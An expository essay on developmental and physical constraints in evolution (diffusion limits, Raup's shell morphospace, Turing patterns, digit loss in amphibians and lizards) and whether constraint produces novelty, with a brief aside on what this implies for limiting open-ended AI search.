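# Developmental and physical constraints in evolution as channels for novelty, and what they imply for limits on open-ended AI

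## What constraint, novelty and open-ended search mean

In evolutionary biology, a constraint is anything that limits or biases the forms that living things can take. Examples include gravity, the way an embryo builds a limb and, in a looser sense, a shortage of food. Biologists have argued for decades over how far constraints, rather than natural selection, explain the pattern of life, and over whether constraints only hold evolution back or also help it produce new things.

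Comparing a fly with a mouse shows why the second question is hard. Both develop under the same physical laws and with many of the same genes. One widely shared gene, *Pax-6*, helps to start the growth of eyes in humans and in cephalopods such as squid, and fruit flies and fish carry versions of it. Their eyes differ enormously because the gene controls other genes that vary from species to species (Tahar, 2022, *Biological constraints as norms in evolution*). Yet animals fall into surprisingly few basic designs. According to *Developmental Constraints*, part of the textbook *Developmental Biology*, there are only about three dozen animal phyla (the major groups, each with its own arrangement of parts), though science-fiction writers can easily imagine more.

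### Mutation, development and selection

An organism's genotype is its heritable information, most of it in DNA. Its phenotype is the body and behaviour that develop from that information. A mutation is a change in the genotype, often a copying error, that happens regardless of what the organism needs. It alters the body only by altering development, the process in which a fertilised egg divides and the resulting cells move, stick together, change shape, signal to one another and die, forming structures such as limbs and eyes. The genotype–phenotype map is the overall rule that assigns a phenotype to each genotype.

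Natural selection comes in once there are variants. Individuals differ, some of the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and where those differences are heritable the next generation contains more of the successful kinds. Selection cannot make the variants itself. (Luck does some sorting too. In a finite population variants can spread or vanish by chance, which biologists call drift, and the biologist Fusco describes drift and selection as siblings because both sort what development has already produced.)

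Biologists use a morphospace, a space whose axes are measurements of form, to discuss forms that do not exist. *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* (Salazar-Ciudad, 2021) gives a simple example with limb length on one axis and limb width on the other. Each animal's limb is a point, a population is a cloud of points, and evolution moves the centre of the cloud. When we plot many species this way, the points form clusters with empty space between them, as with cats and dogs.

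*Two Concepts of Constraint* (Amundson 1994) retells a thought experiment that the biologist Pere Alberch proposed in 1982 about why there are gaps between clusters of forms in morphospace. A single cluster, such as one species of fruit fly, breeds for many generations with random mating, no competition and as much mutation as possible. If selection had kept the gaps empty, the descendants should now spread smoothly across the morphospace. If development cannot produce the forms in the gaps, most of the gaps should remain, perhaps with a few new clusters of creatures too unfit to have lasted in the wild. Alberch leaned toward the second outcome.

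Nobody can run this experiment cleanly because, as Cao, Garai and colleagues (2024) argue in *The logic of monsters*, selection acts throughout embryonic life and is hard to switch off to observe development alone. If embryos with a particular form die very early, that form will appear to be missing, just as it would if development could not produce it. The two causes are still distinct, since a variational constraint limits which variants arise and a selective constraint limits which of those survive. Wagner (2011) gives an example of a selective constraint. Laboratory mutation screens turn up zebrafish embryos with a single central eye, so the form can arise, but the mutation kills them.

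### The 1985 definition

The standard definition of a developmental constraint comes from "Developmental constraints and evolution", a 1985 paper by the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith and colleagues, including Alberch. As Amundson reports it, a developmental constraint is a tendency for some variants to arise more readily than others, or a limit on how much phenotypes can vary, that results from how the developmental system is built and how it works. The definition covers both forms that development rarely makes and forms it cannot make, and it leaves open whether the missing forms would have been useful to the organisms.

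Maynard Smith and his co-authors also separated universal constraints from local ones. A universal constraint follows from laws that hold for every organism. By the law of the lever, for example, a limb reshaped to move faster will push with less force unless something else compensates, and no lineage will evolve a way around that law. A local constraint holds only within some group of organisms. It began at some point in history and may end. Nearly all mammals, for instance, have seven neck vertebrae, whatever the length of the neck, while other vertebrates have other numbers.

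The paper's coauthors disagreed about how much constraints mattered. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller (2024), in *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas*, point out that the paper grants constraints an undoubted and significant role in evolution but urges "extreme caution" in attributing any evolutionary trend to them. The philosopher Amundson found the paper too cooperative because readers could not tell from it that there was a dispute.

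### Constraint on form and constraint on adaptation

Amundson's diagnosis of the fight is that the two sides used one word for two things.

Biologists who study adaptation mostly use "constraint" to mean a constraint on *adaptation*, something that keeps an organism from being as well suited to its life as it might be. Researchers who model foraging, for example, calculate how an animal should feed to get the most energy, given what it can perceive and what food there is. If a bird does worse than they predicted, they look for a limit they missed (perhaps the bird cannot tell rich food from poor) and add it to the model. They recognize a constraint, in this sense, only when performance falls short.

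Developmental biologists use "constraint" to mean a constraint on *form*, a limit on which shapes development can produce, however well or badly those shapes would do. The gaps in Alberch's morphospace were supposed to show this kind of limit, and his diagram has no axis for how well any form would do.

The arrangement of leaves on a stem shows the difference. In many plants, each new leaf appears at a fixed angle from the last, and that angle is a fraction of a full turn made from numbers in the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each number the sum of the previous two). In a 3/5 plant, neighbouring leaves are three-fifths of a turn, or 216 degrees, apart, so the sixth leaf sits directly above the first after three full turns. With fractions from further along the series, the angle gets closer to the "golden" angle of about 137.5 degrees, measured the short way round.

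In the nineteenth century, the mathematician Chauncey Wright proposed an adaptive explanation, that at exactly the golden angle no leaf would ever sit directly over another and shade it. D'Arcy Thompson, the pioneer of mathematical approaches to form, listed several objections, and two of them are hard to answer. The low fractions, which allow frequent overlaps, are much more common in plants than the high ones. And any other angle that is an irrational fraction of the circle would also avoid overlap.

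The botanist Karl Niklas then simulated how much light each pattern catches. Some caught less than others, but a plant could make up the loss by spacing its leaves further apart or tilting them, features that selection can change more easily than the spiral. Niklas concluded that the spiral was not a developmental constraint in the strict sense. G. J. Mitchison had asked instead where the spiral comes from. He assumed that existing leaves and the growing tip give off a substance that stops new leaves from forming nearby, so each new leaf appears at the first spot where the concentration drops low enough. Fibonacci spirals follow from that assumption and from many other spacing rules. Which fraction appears depends on how much the growing tip expands. For example, a sunflower head with an 89/144 pattern at its rim would need a tip that had grown about thirtyfold.

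Amundson sees no contradiction between the two results. The spiral constrains form, because only certain patterns ever appear, but it probably does not constrain adaptation, because the plant can compensate elsewhere. This is about the clearest case of a tight developmental limit that does the organism little or no harm, although the finding about harm rests on simulated plants and one measure of performance, light.

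A constraint on form is also a constraint on adaptation only if a form it rules out would have been better adapted than the forms it permits. That is often impossible to check. For example, four-limbed vertebrates have a single bone in the upper part of each limb, and Amundson doubts that anyone could find out whether two would have been better, for the whole group or for any part of it.

### Positive constraint

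In a passage from his 2002 book that Tahar quotes, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould insisted that the concept of constraint must include "directing causes of particular evolutionary changes" as well as the negative sense of obstacles to selection.

Constraint could lead to novelty in two ways. One is channelling. If development produces some changes more readily than others, and some of those changes happen to be useful, a population may reach the useful ones sooner. The other is the by-product put to use, which Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin made famous in their 1979 essay *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm*. One of their examples is the ceiling of King's College Chapel in Cambridge. Fan vaulting unavoidably leaves spaces between the fans, and the builders decorated the spaces with Tudor roses and portcullises. The decoration suits the spaces very well,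 but nobody designed the vault to make room for it. Tahar gives a biological example that goes back to Darwin, the fontanelles, or soft gaps, in an infant's skull. They come from the way vertebrate skeletons develop, and they came to let the skull deform during birth only in mammals.

The fontanelles show that a structural by-product can become useful, but not how often that happens or whether mammals would have been worse off with some other way of growing a skull. Gould defined constraints, in a sentence that Salazar-Ciudad reproduces, as sources of change or restrictions on change that do not come from the "stated causes within a favored theory", here a theory centred on selection. This definition is so broad that "constraints can be positive" is nearly true by definition, since any helpful influence outside the theory already counts as a constraint. Galis (2018), in *Development and evolutionary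 constraints in animals*, uses the word more narrowly, for a restriction relative to a set of possible options. The claim that constraints in this narrower sense promote novelty is substantive, because it could be false.

### Why many authors now say "bias"

*Why are developmental constraints constraints* traces the word "constraint" to an older picture of selection as a force that drives populations toward better adaptation. Because selection was already seen as the productive force, it was simplest to treat development as something that held it back. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller say that the word's negative connotation, together with newer proposals about how development *facilitates* variation, made "developmental bias" the more fashionable term, because a bias can help as well as hinder. They regard much of the argument over positive and negative constraint as rhetorical, since the 1985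 definition already included bias. In *From Developmental Constraint to Evolvability*, Brigandt likewise finds that researchers in the 1980s already thought of constraint as making some changes easier. He considers constraint and evolvability, the capacity to produce heritable variation that selection can use, to be two aspects of one phenomenon.

Salazar-Ciudad thinks that both words are wrong. In statistics, a bias is a departure from an expected value, so a bias in variation needs an expected distribution of variants to depart from. The only one he can find is what he calls the isotropic expectation, that a body can vary in every direction with equal probability. Hardly anyone states this outright, but it has to be true if selection alone determines the direction of evolution. He argues that nobody has ever proposed how an embryo could produce such variation.

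Salazar-Ciudad illustrates the point with a simulated sheet of cells. Cells along one edge release a signal, and the others contract according to how much of it reaches them, so the sheet folds. If mutations change only the strengths of these interactions, the sheet can vary in just two ways: how strongly it curves overall, and how quickly the curve flattens away from the edge. Making it curve more at some distance from the edge would require substantially rewiring the mechanism. Without development there would be no shapes at all, so development is not interfering with a supply of variation that would otherwise come in every shape. Salazar-Ciudad wants biologists to drop both words and describe which variations a given kind of development makes possible.

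The objection to the baseline is a good one, but the word "bias" can still be useful. Without imagining a body that varies in all directions, a biologist can measure how two developing systems differ in what they readily produce. In this modest sense, developmental bias is the tendency to produce some variants more readily than others, whether or not those variants are beneficial.

### New structures and new functions

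"Novelty" is similarly hard to define. Most biologists want the word to mean more than a change in size or proportion, so a longer leg does not count, but they disagree about what else it requires.

One tradition looks at structure. In 1991 Gerd Müller and Günter Wagner defined a morphological novelty as a structure that corresponds to nothing in the ancestor and to no other part of the same body. The second condition rules out mere repeats, such as one more vertebra in a row. The other tradition looks at function. Ernst Mayr, a leading evolutionary biologist of the mid-twentieth century, counted any newly acquired structure or property that allows its owner to do something new. (There are other definitions, including one that ties novelty to the breakdown of a constraint.)

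Structural and functional definitions of novelty can classify the same trait differently. Cichlid fish have a second set of jaws in the throat, and Nuño de la Rosa and Müller describe how a new joint evolved between the upper throat jaws and the underside of the braincase. On a structural definition, the joint is a fair candidate for novelty regardless of its function. The use of fontanelles in birth was new to mammals, but the gaps themselves were old, so on a strict structural view nothing novel appeared. Most of Gould's by-products are likewise old structures with new uses. They are decent evidence that constraint can contribute to new functions, but much weaker evidence that it produces new structures.

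### Three claims about constraint

People who say that constraint is good for evolution may have any of three claims in mind.

The *weak* claim is that constraint leaves room for novelty. This is easy to accept, because the number of forms a system can produce and the range they cover are different things. Amundson compares development to a grammar, which can permit endlessly many sentences and still forbid most strings of words. (There are infinitely many even numbers, and none of them is odd.)

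The middle claim is that constraint directs which novelty appears. To support it, a biologist has to show that knowing which forms development readily produces helps predict which forms later evolve. Selection makes this difficult because it may have favoured the same forms anyway or shaped the developmental system itself.

The *strong* claim is that constraint yields more useful novelty than a less constrained alternative would. Establishing this requires a comparison with a less constrained case, because even if a constrained lineage produced something new, a freer one might have produced more. Cao and colleagues explain why the comparison has to be modest. Researchers can compare the variants that different developmental processes produce, but no experiment can reveal variation free of development altogether. The testable version of the strong claim therefore concerns a particular limit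 that is tighter in one system than in another, with selection and available time as nearly equal as possible. The answer could easily differ from one limit to another.

Open-ended search is a process, natural or artificial, that keeps producing new things without a fixed final goal. Evolution is the usual model for it, and some researchers are trying to build AI systems that likewise invent new problems, programs or designs for as long as they run. Nobody can list in advance what such a system will produce, which is a good reason to limit it, but the worry is that limits tight enough to keep it safe will also make it repeat itself. Some AI papers cite the biological case, which is appealing because evolution has worked under limits from the start and still produces new things. If the record supports only the weak claim, a developer knows that limits need not end a system's creativity, but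 has no grounds yet to expect them to increase it.

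## Physical limits on size and form

D'Arcy Thompson's *On Growth and Form* (1917) is the classic attempt to explain the shapes of living things by geometry and physical force. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, Thompson proposed that tissues resemble foams and liquids closely enough for the comparison to explain some of their mechanics. Physics limits evolution by ruling out some bodies, whatever genes a lineage has. It also makes some shapes easy to produce, because cells and molecules settle into them much as soap bubbles settle into spheres.

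### Surface, volume and diffusion

If an animal becomes *s* times longer, wider and taller without changing shape, its surface area grows by a factor of s² and its volume by s³, so it has only 1/s as much surface for each unit of volume. This is the square-cube law. The law is why an elephant cannot have the proportions of a mouse. The strength of a leg bone depends on its cross-sectional area, while the load on it depends on the animal's volume. The law also affects breathing, since oxygen comes in through a surface and the whole volume uses it.

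The oxygen then has to reach the cells inside. If nothing stirs the fluid, it travels by diffusion, the spreading that results from random molecular motion. Picture a molecule that jumps a distance δ to the left or right, at random, every τ seconds. Its average displacement stays at zero because the left and right jumps cancel. Its average *squared* displacement grows by δ² with every jump, so after a time t it is δ²t/τ. Physicists define the diffusion coefficient D as δ²/2τ, which turns the expression into 2Dt. The time needed to cover a distance L is therefore roughly

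t ≈ L²/2D.

In water, D for oxygen is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second. Crossing 1 millimetre takes about 250 seconds, or 4 minutes. Crossing 1 centimetre takes 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours, because ten times the distance takes a hundred times as long. (A metre would take about eight years.)

The size limit also depends on how quickly the body uses oxygen. In a ball of tissue that uses oxygen at a steady rate M per unit volume, the oxygen flowing inward across any inner sphere of radius r must equal what the tissue inside that sphere uses. This means 4πr²D(dc/dr) = 4πr³M/3, where c is the local oxygen concentration and D is the diffusion coefficient. If the ball has radius R, c falls by MR²/6D between the surface and the centre. In water with oxygen concentration C, the centre runs out of oxygen when that fall equals C, so the maximum radius is √(6DC/M). Doubling the maximum radius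 therefore requires four times the oxygen concentration in the water or a quarter of the demand per unit volume.

*Respiration kinetics and allometric scaling in the demosponge Halichondria panicea* reports that diffusion alone stops being enough for animals at a diameter of 1 to 2 millimetres. Pierce (2025) points out in *The Evolution of Large Organism Size* that plants relying on diffusion alone would have stayed a few centimetres tall.

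### Gills, lungs and circulation

Large organisms avoid depending on diffusion over long distances. One way is to keep every living cell close to water, as all the earliest-branching animal groups do, according to *Bodily Complexity*. Sponges, for example, draw water through their bodies. *Oxygen regulation in the earliest animals* found in experiments that sponges adjust their internal oxygen by contracting, without nerves, muscles or a true circulation.

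The other way is bulk flow, in which moving fluid carries everything dissolved in it. The slime mould *Physarum* is a single cell that can spread over many centimetres. The walls of its veins contract in waves and push its contents back and forth at up to 0.048 millimetres per second, by Pierce's figures. At that speed, a centimetre takes about three and a half minutes instead of the seven hours diffusion would take, although real progress is slower because the flow keeps reversing. Travel time in a steady flow is proportional to distance rather than to its square, so the advantage over diffusion grows with size. Hearts and blood vessels provide the same advantage in animals. Gills and lungs make up for the shortage of surface by folding a large, thin exchange area into a small space, which leaves diffusion only the last short step between water or air and blood.

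The history of gills suggests that the oxygen limit did not by itself cause these organs to evolve. In the usual account, the ancestors of vertebrates were small and worm-like, breathed through their skin, and used the slits in their throats to filter food. Early vertebrates later began using the flow of water through the slits to breathe, which allowed larger and more active bodies.

Sackville, Cameron and Brauner (2026), in *Gills are not the primary site of gas exchange*, tested part of this account on the acorn worm *Protoglossus graveolens*, a distant marine relative of vertebrates that filters food through gill slits. The worms survive cutting, so the researchers measured how much oxygen whole worms took up in sealed chambers, cut each worm behind the gills, and measured the halves after a night's recovery. They used seven worms at 10°C and eight at 20°C, where the demand for oxygen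 was 1.9 times as high. If the gills were important for breathing, the halves without them should have taken up less oxygen. They took up at least as much per gram as the halves with gills, and where they took up more, the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the size of the pieces. The evidence is limited because the researchers could not see whether the worms were pumping water normally, did not test them in oxygen-poor water, and used a living worm as a stand-in for an extinct ancestor.

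*Evolutionary Integration and Glucocorticoid Regulation of the Respiratory System* attributes a different original function to gills, exchanging ions and controlling acidity, but also places oxygen uptake later. It traces lungs to outpouchings of the foregut in early bony fishes.

The slits already existed for some other reason. The oxygen limit made a better breathing surface advantageous, and selection could then enlarge them. The limit is a selective constraint, as defined earlier, because a thick body without a supply system can arise but suffocates. It does not set the same maximum size for all animals. Fish can alter the area of their gills, though *Shrinking body sizes in response to warming* lists drawbacks of a larger area, including more work to keep salt and water in balance and more exposure to toxins and parasites.

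### Raup's shells

It is clear why bodies that would suffocate don't exist, but the absence of some shell forms is harder to explain. Snails and their relatives enlarge a shell by adding material at its rim, and many of these shells approximate a logarithmic spiral, a curve that keeps its shape as it grows. In 1966 the palaeontologist David Raup used this spiral, which Thompson had already applied to shells, to build the first well-known morphospace. In *Morphospaces, the Possible, and the Actual*, Solé regards it as a considerable feat that Raup could describe so many shells with so few independent numbers.

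Raup treated a shell as the path traced by the outline of its opening as it turns around an axis and expands. The expansion rate, W, is the factor by which the spiral's radius grows in one full turn, so a spiral with starting radius r₀ has radius r₀W^(θ/2π) after turning through an angle θ. With W = 2, three turns make the radius eight times as large. D is the ratio of a whorl's inner radius to its outer radius, and measures how far the opening sits from the axis. T is the rate at which the opening moves along the axis. A T of zero gives a flat coil like a nautilus shell, and a high T gives a tall snail shell. S describes the shape of the opening, from circular to elliptical.

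If S stays fixed, the other three numbers form the axes of a cube. Real shells fill only a small part of it. Gould, in *The Evolutionary Biology of Constraint* (1980), wrote that two major traditions had dominated explanations of this. The one that prevailed under the modern synthesis, the twentieth-century theory that joined natural selection to genetics, holds that evolution can reach every part of the cube, but shells in the empty parts would be badly adapted. The main alternative is that the animals cannot build the missing shells. A third possibility is that the gaps partly reflect the choice of axes. How much of the cube is empty depends on the range chosen for each axis, and some real shells do not fit inside it at all. Raup assumed a tube that widens in constant proportion, but *A universal power law for modelling the growth and form of teeth, claws, horns, thorns, beaks, and shells*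 reports that the shells of a nautilus, a snail and two other molluscs widen more slowly.

Ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid with mostly flat coils, have provided the best test. Most of them stay within the part of the space where successive whorls touch. If a whorl's outer edge is at radius r, its inner edge is at Dr and the outer edge of the previous whorl is at r/W, so the whorls touch only if Dr ≤ r/W, or W ≤ 1/D. Tendler, Mayo and Alon (2015), in *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells*, note that shells beyond this boundary existed among the group's probable ancestors and again in some late ammonoids. These open coils are possible but disadvantageous, because they are weaker and slip through water less easily.

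Tendler and colleagues explain the occupied region by trade-offs. If a shell has several tasks and no shape is best at all of them, selection should favour the best compromises, the shapes that cannot improve at one task without getting worse at another. Under fairly general assumptions, the best compromises among three tasks form a triangle, with a specialist at each corner. They analysed several hundred genera of ammonoids and found that the plot of W against D was roughly triangular. They matched the corners to economical use of shell material, low drag and fast growth. Adding S turned the triangle into a pyramid with five corners. After each of three mass extinctions, the survivors' descendants spread over nearly the same triangle again. For any two of the periods between extinctions, the triangles' shared area was 71 to 84 per cent of the total area they covered.

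The refilling is impressive because it shows that the region was not an accident of one radiation. It is weaker evidence for the particular tasks, because the researchers inferred those tasks from the corners and chose fast growth from several candidates without fossil data on growth. The survivors also inherited their ancestors' way of making shells, so a shared developmental limit would predict some refilling too. *Shell Geometry in Paleozoic Ammonoids* (Saunders, Work and Nikolaeva, 2002), which supplied data for the analysis, attributes the pattern to a combination of function, ancestry, outside factors and luck.

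A better test would be to make the missing forms. Olson (2019) proposes checking whether organisms can occupy an empty region at all. If they can but do worse there, that supports the explanation by selection. If development cannot produce the forms, an experimenter can try to create them by surgery or other manipulation and see how they perform. Good performance would mean that development had been preventing a useful form. For ammonoids, a researcher can tow a plastic model of a missing shell through water and measure its drag but, without living embryos, cannot test whether an ammonoid could have grown it.

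### Turing's mechanism

Diffusion can also make patterns, although it normally evens things out, as when ink spreads through water. In 1952 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that two substances spreading through a tissue and reacting with each other could turn a nearly uniform state into a regular pattern.

In the version that biologists usually describe, one substance is an activator, with concentration u, and the other an inhibitor, with concentration v. The activator promotes the production of both. The inhibitor suppresses both, and it spreads faster. Their concentrations follow two equations:

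∂u/∂t = f(u, v) + D_u∇²u

∂v/∂t = g(u, v) + D_v∇²v

Here f and g are the net rates at which reactions produce each substance, and D_u and D_v are the diffusion coefficients. The term ∇²u is positive where the concentration of activator is lower than in the surrounding area, so diffusion raises low concentrations and lowers high ones.

Both substances start at a uniform level where production and loss balance. If one spot has slightly too much activator by chance, it makes more of both substances. Much of the inhibitor spreads sideways, so too little remains to stop the peak from growing. The surroundings receive more inhibitor than their own activator can overcome, which prevents a second peak from forming there. Another peak can form further away, where the inhibitor has thinned out.

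To find the spacing, add a faint ripple of wavelength λ to the uniform state and ask whether it grows. Let a and b be the rates at which f changes with u and with v, and let c and d be the same for g. In this system a and c are positive and b and d are negative. Without diffusion, the uniform state is stable if a + d < 0 and ad − bc > 0. With diffusion, and with k = 2π/λ, the ripple grows if

D_uD_vk⁴ − (D_va + D_ud)k² + (ad − bc) < 0.

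This can happen only if D_va + D_ud is greater than 2√[D_uD_v(ad − bc)], which in turn requires the inhibitor to diffuse faster than the activator. At the threshold, a single wavelength starts to grow:

λ = 2π[D_uD_v/(ad − bc)]^(1/4).

To illustrate the scale with made-up numbers, let a, b, c and d be 1, −2, 2 and −3 thousandths per second. The pattern then appears once the inhibitor diffuses more than nine times as fast as the activator, and if D_u is 10⁻¹² square metres per second, the peaks start out about a third of a millimetre apart. The spacing would double if both substances diffused four times as fast, and halve if all the reactions ran four times as fast. It does not depend on the length of the tissue, so a tissue twice as long gets about twice as many peaks. As with oxygen, distance scales with the square root of time, so the same relation that limits oxygen supply in a thick body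 also sets the width of a stripe.

Evenly spaced stripes do not prove that a tissue works this way. For some of the same organs, *Periodic pattern formation during embryonic development* describes rival models in which mechanical forces help create the spacing. Testing for a reaction–diffusion mechanism requires disturbing the supposed activators and inhibitors. In *Perturbation analysis of a multi-morphogen Turing reaction-diffusion stripe patterning system*, Economou, Monk and Green (2020) did this with the ridges that run across the roof of a mammal's mouth. They mapped the activity of four families of signalling molecules (FGF, Hh, Wnt and BMP) and then blocked each family. Each block changed the stripes differently, and comparing the changes with mathematical predictions ruled out many possible networks. The timing of the pattern indicated that FGF and Wnt start it as activators, with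 Hh as the inhibitor. This is good evidence that a reaction–diffusion network with more than Turing's two substances lays out the ridges, although *Periodic pattern formation during embryonic development* describes an earlier two-signal model with the roles of FGF and Hh reversed.

The ridges on the roof of a mouse's mouth form roughly as expected if their spacing is fixed. *Patterning of palatal rugae through sequential addition reveals an anterior/posterior boundary in palatal development* reports that most of the nine ridges appear one after another in a widening gap between older ones. The embryo does not need a separate genetic instruction for each ridge, and a mutation that lengthened the palate could add a ridge. Biologists have proposed similar mechanisms for digits and teeth. Whether another ridge is a novelty depends on the definition. Müller and Wagner's 1991 definition excludes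 repeats of existing structures, while *Phenotypic Novelty in EvoDevo* (Peterson and Müller, 2016) counts a new repeated element as a novelty.

### Physics and the first animals

The biologists Stuart Newman and Gerd Müller think that physical effects of this kind supplied the basic forms of the first animals. Newman (2019), in *Inherency of Form and Function in Animal Development and Evolution*, describes a "parts kit" of layered, hollow, elongated and segmented tissues, with appendages and branching tubes. He attributes these forms to adhesion, contraction, polarity (a difference between one end of a cell and the other), chemical oscillation and diffusion. Each of these processes, together with the molecules that bring it into play, is called a dynamical patterning module.

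Cell sorting is the simplest case. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* models it by placing black and white cells, surrounded by fluid, at random on a grid. Each contact between cells, or between a cell and the fluid, has an energy that depends on the two things touching, and a cell's energy is the sum over its eight neighbours. The basic move is to pick a cell and check whether swapping it with a neighbour would lower the energy. Repeated swaps sort the mixture, much as oil and water separate. If one type sticks to its own kind more strongly than the other does, it tends to form a core inside a layer of the other, so a two-layered body can develop without any cell having information about the layout.

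Newman and Müller argue that single-celled ancestors already had sticky surface molecules and ways of signalling. When these cells began to clump, perhaps because calcium levels in the water changed, the same molecules had new effects at the scale of the clump. Peterson and Müller describe a "pre-Mendelian" world in which the physical properties of cells shaped the clumps and the link between genotype and phenotype was much looser than it is today. Genetic changes later made the forms more reliable.

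Critics accept that membranes and cell clusters can assemble themselves, but they object to the idea that genes became involved only later. Choanoflagellates, the closest living single-celled relatives of animals, share some of the molecules that animals use for signalling and gene control, so genes were involved from the beginning. Part of this dispute is about emphasis, since the proposal itself relies on gene products. Peterson and Müller say that complex shapes could appear only after cells put existing adhesion proteins, the cadherins, to new use. *Dynamical Patterning Modules, Biogeneric Materials, and the Evolution of Multicellular Plants* holds that physics and genetics always act together in development.

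A more serious difficulty is the limited historical evidence. Experiments on modern cells and simulations can show that adhesion is *enough* to make a layered ball, but not that the first layered animals arose that way, and soft clumps of cells leave few fossils. The loose link between genes and form is also a problem for the theory. If a favourable shape depended mainly on conditions in the water, selecting it would not reliably preserve any genes for it, as Peterson and Müller acknowledge. Physics could have produced new shapes in that period, but evolution could not have built on them very well until they were more reliably inherited.

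### Convergence

Convergence, the independent evolution of similar features in separate lineages, looks like the most direct evidence that physical law narrows the possibilities. For example, Pierce finds that fungi, plants, animals, slime moulds and the group that includes brown algae all use bulk flow for long-distance transport, but drive it in different ways. Another example is countercurrent exchange, in which blood flows through a gill in the opposite direction to the water. Blood leaving the gill meets the freshest water, so it takes up oxygen along the whole surface. If both flowed in the same direction, their oxygen levels would soon even out. Modern fish use this arrangement, and Hou, Hughes and colleagues (2023), in *Gill function in an early arthropod*, propose it for a trilobite that lived about 450 million years ago, based on a computer simulation of water moving around the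 fossil gills.

Cases like these make it likely that a problem set by physics has few good solutions, at least among those evolution can find. We can infer less from them about structure. *Globins in the marine annelid Platynereis dumerilii* describes the vascular systems of animals as diverse solutions to the same problem, and insects mostly deliver oxygen through air-filled tubes rather than in blood. Physics predicts that a large, active body will have some means of bulk transport, and a heart is only one way to provide it.

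Similarity between lineages also does not show that physics was the cause. According to Peterson and Müller, cichlids and wrasses separately evolved an extra joint in their throat jaws. Both are fish that started with similar jaws, so shared development may have made the joint easy to evolve twice. Nobody knows how many workable designs have never evolved, so a count of convergent features has nothing to be compared with. Solé asks whether life's forms are one repertoire among many possible ones or whether another biosphere would look largely familiar. All the lineages available for comparison share one planet and one origin.

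The evidence clearly supports the weak claim, that constraint leaves room for novelty. No lineage has escaped the diffusion law, yet animals have become large in many different ways. The evidence partly supports the middle claim. Turing's mechanism and cell sorting favour particular forms, and the palate experiment shows such a bias in an embryo, but none of this shows that the forms a tissue makes most readily are the ones that later evolved.

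This evidence does not establish the strong claim, because nobody can rerun evolution with faster diffusion. Experimenters can vary the oxygen supply, and *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* found that a larger supply can hold back the evolution of larger bodies in yeast. Loosening a limit therefore does not always have the obvious effect. For gills, though, a simple argument counts against the strong claim. If oxygen diffused a thousand times faster, gilled bodies would still be possible, and so would many thick bodies that now suffocate.

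## How embryos turn random mutation into patterned variation

Random mutation can change bodies in a patterned way because many different mutations can affect the same developmental process in the same way. Suppose anything that slows cell division in a growing foot removes the same toe. That toe will be missing fairly often and the others hardly ever, even if the mutations are spread evenly across the DNA. Amphibian toes and rodent molars are two of the best-known examples.

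### Toes in frogs and salamanders

A limb starts as a limb bud, a small bulge of dividing cells on the side of the body. In the early 1980s Alberch and his colleague Emily Gale tested what happens when the bud has too few cells. They used the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, and the axolotl, a Mexican salamander.

*Pere Alberch and the Evolutionary Significance of Experimental Teratology* (Sánchez Arteaga, 2024) describes how Alberch and Gale anaesthetised each larva, pricked the bud of its left hind limb in four places, and covered the bud for 25 minutes with filter paper soaked in colchicine, a drug that stops cells from dividing. They left the right foot untreated for comparison. They also repeated the procedure with a salt solution instead of the drug, to check whether the pricking itself caused damage. More than 90 per cent of the animals survived.

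About a third of the animals in each species lost a whole digit. The frogs lost digit 1, on the big-toe side, much more often than any other, while the axolotls lost only digit 5, on the opposite side of the foot. Some animals also lost single toe bones, and that pattern differed between the species too.

In a 1985 paper, Alberch and Gale compared these results with the toes of wild species. Frog species that have lost a toe typically lack the first, while salamanders lose the fifth and sometimes the fourth. The drug had reproduced each group's pattern of loss.

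The order in which the toes form explains the match. In frogs, digits 4 and 5 appear first, followed by 3, 2 and 1. In axolotls, digits 1 and 2 appear first, followed by 3, 4 and 5. *Evolutionary patterns in ontogenetic transformation* (Alberch and Blanco, 1996) describes this reversal as unique to salamanders. In both groups, the last toe to form is the first to disappear. According to *The role of timing in the development and evolution of the limb* (Zhu and Tabin, 2023), the alternation of digit and gap appears to come from a Turing-like mechanism, in which the width of the limb bud determines how many digits fit. Which digit is missing also depends on the order of formation, because when the early digits form from a small stock of cells, too few remain for the last one.

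Many kinds of mutation can have the same visible result. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller point out that a mutation might affect how fast cells divide, how they stick together or how they migrate, and any of these changes can reduce the number of cells available to form toes.

Using two species made the experiment much more persuasive. If colchicine always damaged the same side of the foot, both species would have lost the same toe. The treated animals lost their toes within one lifetime, so selection can't explain which toes they lost, even if frogs have the least use for their first toe.

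Selection may still explain why a lineage loses a toe at all. *Digits Lost or Gained?* reports digit loss in five of the ten salamander families, though in fairly few species. Alberch and Gale associated it with small bodies and with adults that keep juvenile features. Selection for a small body could shrink the limb bud, and development would then determine which toe is lost. Frogs inherited their order of toe formation from one common ancestor and salamanders inherited theirs from another, so the contrast between the two groups is in effect a single comparison and weaker evidence than the number of species suggests.

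### Variation in wild salamanders and lizards

Wild salamanders show similar regularities without any drug. Alberch and Blanco describe the tropical American genus *Bolitoglossa*, whose species differ in how many juvenile features the adults keep. Most of the species they compared usually have three bones in one row of the ankle, but the most juvenile-like species has two. Individuals occasionally differ from the rest of their species. In the two least juvenile-like species, every such individual had four bones, as some relatives with more fully developed feet do. In the more juvenile-like species that normally have three, every such individual had two. The exceptions were always one step along the same sequence, in the direction expected from the species' general stage of development.

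*Thorius* salamanders are among the smallest four-limbed animals. Hanken (1985) counted nine arrangements of the wrist cartilages in the genus, more than in all 12 related genera of typically larger salamanders, and six of the nine were found only there. The trend toward fewer separate cartilages did not depend on how the animals moved or where they lived, so it is unlikely that each arrangement is an adaptation to a particular way of life. Smaller limbs had produced more kinds of wrist, but it is doubtful that these count as novelties, because they have fewer separate parts and no new kind of part.

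Lizards support the rule about the last toe but complicate the explanation. Australian skinks of the genus *Hemiergis* have five, four, three or two toes, depending on the population. Zhu and Tabin report that these skinks lost toes in the reverse of the order in which five-toed skinks develop them. In a five-toed embryo, however, the last toe begins to form while the first is still adding bones. If evolution had only stopped development early, the remaining toes would be missing bones, but they have the full number.

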